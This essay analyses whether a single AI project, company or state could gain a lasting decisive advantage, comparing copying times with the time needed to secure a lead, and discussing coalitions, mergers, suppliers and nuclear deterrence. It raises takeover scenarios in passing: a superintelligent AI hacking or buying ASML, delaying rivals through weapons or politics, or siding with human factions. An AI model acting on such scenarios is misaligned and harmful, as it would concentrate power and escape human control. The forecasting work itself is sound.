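The size of the jump doesn't by itself determine whether one project wins, though a larger jump may be harder to copy or may let the leader act faster. Anyone who argues that a jump will produce a single winner has to show that rivals would take sufficiently longer to copy it than the leader would need to act. Even then, the leader might decide not to use its advantage, or its government might stop it.

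### What the four positions require

Few writers on the subject give figures for all of these quantities, so some of the entries below are the assumptions a position needs to reach its conclusion.

| Position | Source of the advance | Copying time | Share of the leader's progress made in-house | Time to secure the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump puts one project ahead | Private to one project, such as a secret insight or an AI that improves itself | Months or years | Nearly all, once AI does most of the research | Days to months |
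| Several projects jump together | Shared, such as new chips or published methods | Days or weeks, mostly through rivals' own work | Small | Longer than the gap between the jumps |
| Ideas and models spread | Research around the world, or one project's work that soon leaks or goes on sale | Shorter than the time to secure the lead | Small | Years, because the leader must overcome everyone else |
| A lead grows while progress is smooth | Many small advances, some of them secret | Months, and no shorter when research speeds up | Large, perhaps 30 percent or more | Falls to between four months and three years |

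The in-house share matters because a leader that relies on published work can't keep most of its progress from rivals. Bostrom and Christiano could both be right, but about different advances. The in-house share is high almost by definition for an AI that does nearly all of its own research, but not for a chatbot built mostly from published methods.

### Four illustrations

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

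| Illustration | Copying time | Time to secure the lead | Can the lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea that is easy to copy | 4 months | 24 months | No |
| An advance that needs scarce computers | 18 months | 6 months | Yes |
| Two projects that jump six weeks apart | 6 weeks | 1 week | Yes |
| A smooth race, at first | 3 months | 24 months | No |
| The same race, later | 9 months | 6 months | Yes |

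Even if the easily copied idea produced a very large jump, its discoverer would still face an equal rival with 20 months of work left to do. If the jump depended on scarce computers, a rival could steal the complete design on the first day and still have to wait for hardware. The result would reverse if the rival could rent enough computers within five months.

Several projects can make the jump and one of them can still win. If the first project jumps six weeks before the second and secures its lead in one week, it has won five weeks before the second project jumps.

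The smooth race produces a winner without any jump, but only because both times change. No lead would last if the copying time rose to nine months but securing the lead still took 24, or if securing the lead took only six months but copying still took three. If both times change at a steady pace over the same period, they are equal seven-eighths of the way through, at a little over eight months. Halfway through, copying takes six months and securing the lead takes 15, so an observer could reasonably conclude that nobody was about to win.

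These results are only as reliable as the estimates of how long it takes to secure a lead and how long it takes to copy an advance. The lead in the smooth race would disappear if securing it took 50 percent longer than expected, and the easily copied idea would give a lasting lead only if copying took more than six times as long as expected. Estimates of how fast the computing needed to catch up falls imply that a rival with a tenth of the leader's computers might need anything from five months to more than three years. That range could change the answer in every illustration except the one in which the leader needs only a week.

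### Rivals that pool their work

Followers can shorten the copying time by sharing their secrets. Suppose the leader comes up with 30 ideas a month, each of two rivals comes up with 20, and all three keep their ideas secret. Everyone else publishes 30. The leader gains 60 ideas a month and each rival gains 50. If the two rivals pool their work, each gains 70 and catches up by 10 a month, although neither has become better at research. A leader 120 ideas ahead would lose its lead in a year.

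The pool must also keep its shared ideas from the leader. If half of them leak, the leader gains 80 a month and moves ahead again. In this example, pooling stops helping the rivals catch up once a quarter of their ideas leak. A larger coalition of firms or countries has more people who might talk, so it may have more trouble keeping leaks below that level.

Kokotajlo replied that a successful coalition is "just another project". That follows from the definition of a project if the members put their research under single control. If they only exchange methods, each can still act alone, and several projects remain. Kokotajlo was less comfortable calling the whole world economy a project, because almost everyone takes part in the economy, whereas a few people would control the AI of even a broad coalition.

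His reply preserves the claim that one project would win, but makes it less specific. Both a company that dominates everyone else and an alliance that contains most of the world's population would count as one project. Someone worried about a small group taking power has much less reason to worry about the alliance, unless a few people inside it control the AI.

Countries might also form a bloc to pull ahead together. In Forethought's economic model, a bloc that trades only among its members can outgrow the rest of the world if it starts with more than half of world output and prevents its technology from spreading. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

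Potential members of a bloc may refuse to join because they fear being left behind later. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less of a problem because its government could stop a group from breaking away.

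### Whether a company could win, or only a state

Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. A company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company's work, and can take the company over once its growing power becomes clear.

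A company therefore has to secure its lead before its rivals catch up and before its government acts. Suppose rivals need 18 months to copy an advance and the company needs six months to secure its lead. The company will still fail if its government takes over after three months. But rivals will not have the advance yet, so the government inherits a lead with 15 months left. It may also need less time to secure that lead because it already has an army.

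Governments may not act in time. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought governments could easily monitor very large projects but might find it hard to trace a small one designed to be secret from the start. They might also fail to notice what was going on if companies and academics disputed that their research was dangerous.

Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of its government instead of fighting it. In the discussion of Grace's post, one reader pointed out a possible precedent, the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo thought an AI would have allies too, because it could advise one human faction against another. The precedent suggests that a small group can defeat a much larger one. But neither empire had time to copy Spanish weapons and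 ships, whereas a government might already be using AI almost as good as the company's.

States may be worse than companies at keeping secrets. Kokotajlo recalled that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He argued that whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. Forethought similarly expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, whose firms would compete to sell the new technology abroad. Rivals may therefore take longer to copy a company's technology, while a state may need less time to secure its lead. A secretive project with state backing could have both advantages.

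Forethought suggests that other countries might still threaten to go to war or withhold essential chipmaking parts unless the leading country gave them its model weights. These threats would be weaker against a group of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain. But countries outside the group might be more inclined to steal the weights or attack if they feared the group would rule them, so Forethought recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

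### What merging projects would do

A merger can lengthen the copying time, even without new technology, by removing the nearest rival. In 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic on the simulated network attack within weeks, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If the United States merged its leading companies, the merged project's closest competitor might be about seven months behind instead of a few weeks. A leader that needed three months to secure its position could then have enough time to do so.

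Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons why the effect of merging Western projects is hard to predict. Combining their computers should speed up the merged project, but more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas could slow it down. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan.

The effect on theft is also uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it is also a more valuable target, so thieves may try harder and start earlier. If it grows large enough, it may also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct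 and no commercial need to sell its best systems.

The leader might promote a merger for its own benefit. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world imagined a leading American company proposing that everyone combine their computers to beat China. The fine print would give most of the computing power to the company's AI or put its managers in charge.

Computing power also limits how small a winning state could be. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo argued that even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff. He first assumed that Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but then conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly. To keep the example, he had to assume that catching up would take six months.

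### Selling access without giving away the lead

Kokotajlo expects a company with superintelligence to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best. Customers would still buy it, because everything else on the market would be much worse. The leader could then earn money without showing rivals its most advanced work. This is harder if a competitor has something nearly as good as the leader's best AI, since customers could buy that instead.

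Selling AI may also spread other technology. Forethought expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories, for example, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The resulting robots would be in Germany, where rivals could examine them and the government could tax the profits. If the leader needs a large share of the world's factories to secure its lead, its sales could help other countries stay competitive.

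Suppliers have some power over the leader, too. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that if a rival AI company were six months behind, ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the rival instead. If rivals could copy the leader quickly, suppliers could demand more for their help, and the leader would take longer to secure its lead.

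Kokotajlo thought that superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to help build rival machines. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies already keep important data offline and in their employees' heads. He thought replacing ASML's machines would take the leader many months. They disagree about *S*, and this would matter even if they agreed on how quickly the AI itself could be copied.

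### How long it takes to secure a lead

*S* depends partly on what the leader plans to do, because a leader without a plan might never secure its lead, however long copying takes. The essay *Winning arms races* asks what a country would do with a one-year lead over China. The country might attack Chinese AI programmes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent. If the leader's economy grew by 10 percent that year and the rival's by 3 percent, the leader would have gained less than 7 percent on its rival, which is far from a lasting advantage.

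A military plan depends on the armed forces putting the technology to use. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of three to seven months means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If that remains true, even the 18-month lead in the illustration would be too short. The argument is weaker if AI can design weapons, run factories and plan operations with little help from existing military organisations.

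Nuclear weapons can also make *S* very long. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House national security official, argued that attacking would remain a huge gamble even if AI made a first strike 95 percent effective. Against 200 nuclear weapons, such a strike would leave ten. They accept that a very fast takeoff could leave the other side vulnerable for a while, because it would have too little time to adapt. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one country disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which no nuclear power has been able to do for decades.

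Whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world depends on how fast machines can build more machines. In the scenario Davidson thought most plausible, the company starts with a six-month lead and about $250 billion in physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in six months, that capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson imagined a doubling time that started at about a month and shortened as the company grew. He found this scenario more plausible than he had at first, but would still bet against it.

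The leader might not have to secure its lead before its rivals would first have caught up, because it could use its early advantage to delay them. Suppose copying takes six months and securing the lead takes 12. If the leader sets its rivals back by eight months in month five, copying takes 14 months and the lead can last. The participant who imagined the merger expected a superintelligent AI to find a way to delay rivals within about three months, through weapons or politics. If so, the first comparison to make is between the copying time and the time needed to find such a way.

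### Observations that would change the estimates

Each of the disputed assumptions has consequences that people could observe before anyone gained a decisive advantage.

| Assumption | What to observe | Evidence for one lasting leader | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advance | When projects with the same chips make the same jump | They jump many months apart | They jump within weeks of getting the chips |
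| Copying time | How long rivals take to match successive jumps | It stays the same or rises as research speeds up | It falls at least as fast as research speeds up |
| In-house share | Where the methods in the leading model came from | Most came from secret internal work | Most came from published work |
| Secrecy | The gap between a project's best internal model and its best released one | It grows much more at the leader than elsewhere | It stays small, or grows equally everywhere |
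| Time to secure the lead | How long armies and factories take to put new AI to wide use | It falls below the copying time | It remains at several years |

Rivals took four to six months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, and OpenAI later matched Mythos on one test in about three weeks. The shorter time is weak evidence that copying has become faster, because OpenAI was probably close to the result already. A better test would follow the same rivals through several advances of similar size and kind, and record when each rival started work.

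If research became ten times faster and copying still took four months, Kokotajlo's premise that leaks happen at a human pace would look much stronger. If copying fell to two weeks, leaks and imitation would have kept up with research, and the leader would be no further ahead in research progress than before.

The gap between internal and released models also needs careful interpretation, because a project may hold back a model because it is unsafe, without using it to get ahead. Outsiders would learn more if each developer told an auditor when it finished a model, began using it for its own research, and released it.

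Governments could also deliberately change how long copying takes. In *AI 2040*, a policy plan that Kokotajlo wrote with many co-authors and discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China agree to be highly transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. If that transparency covered their methods, each country could copy the other's advances sooner and see whether the other was withholding a growing share of its work.
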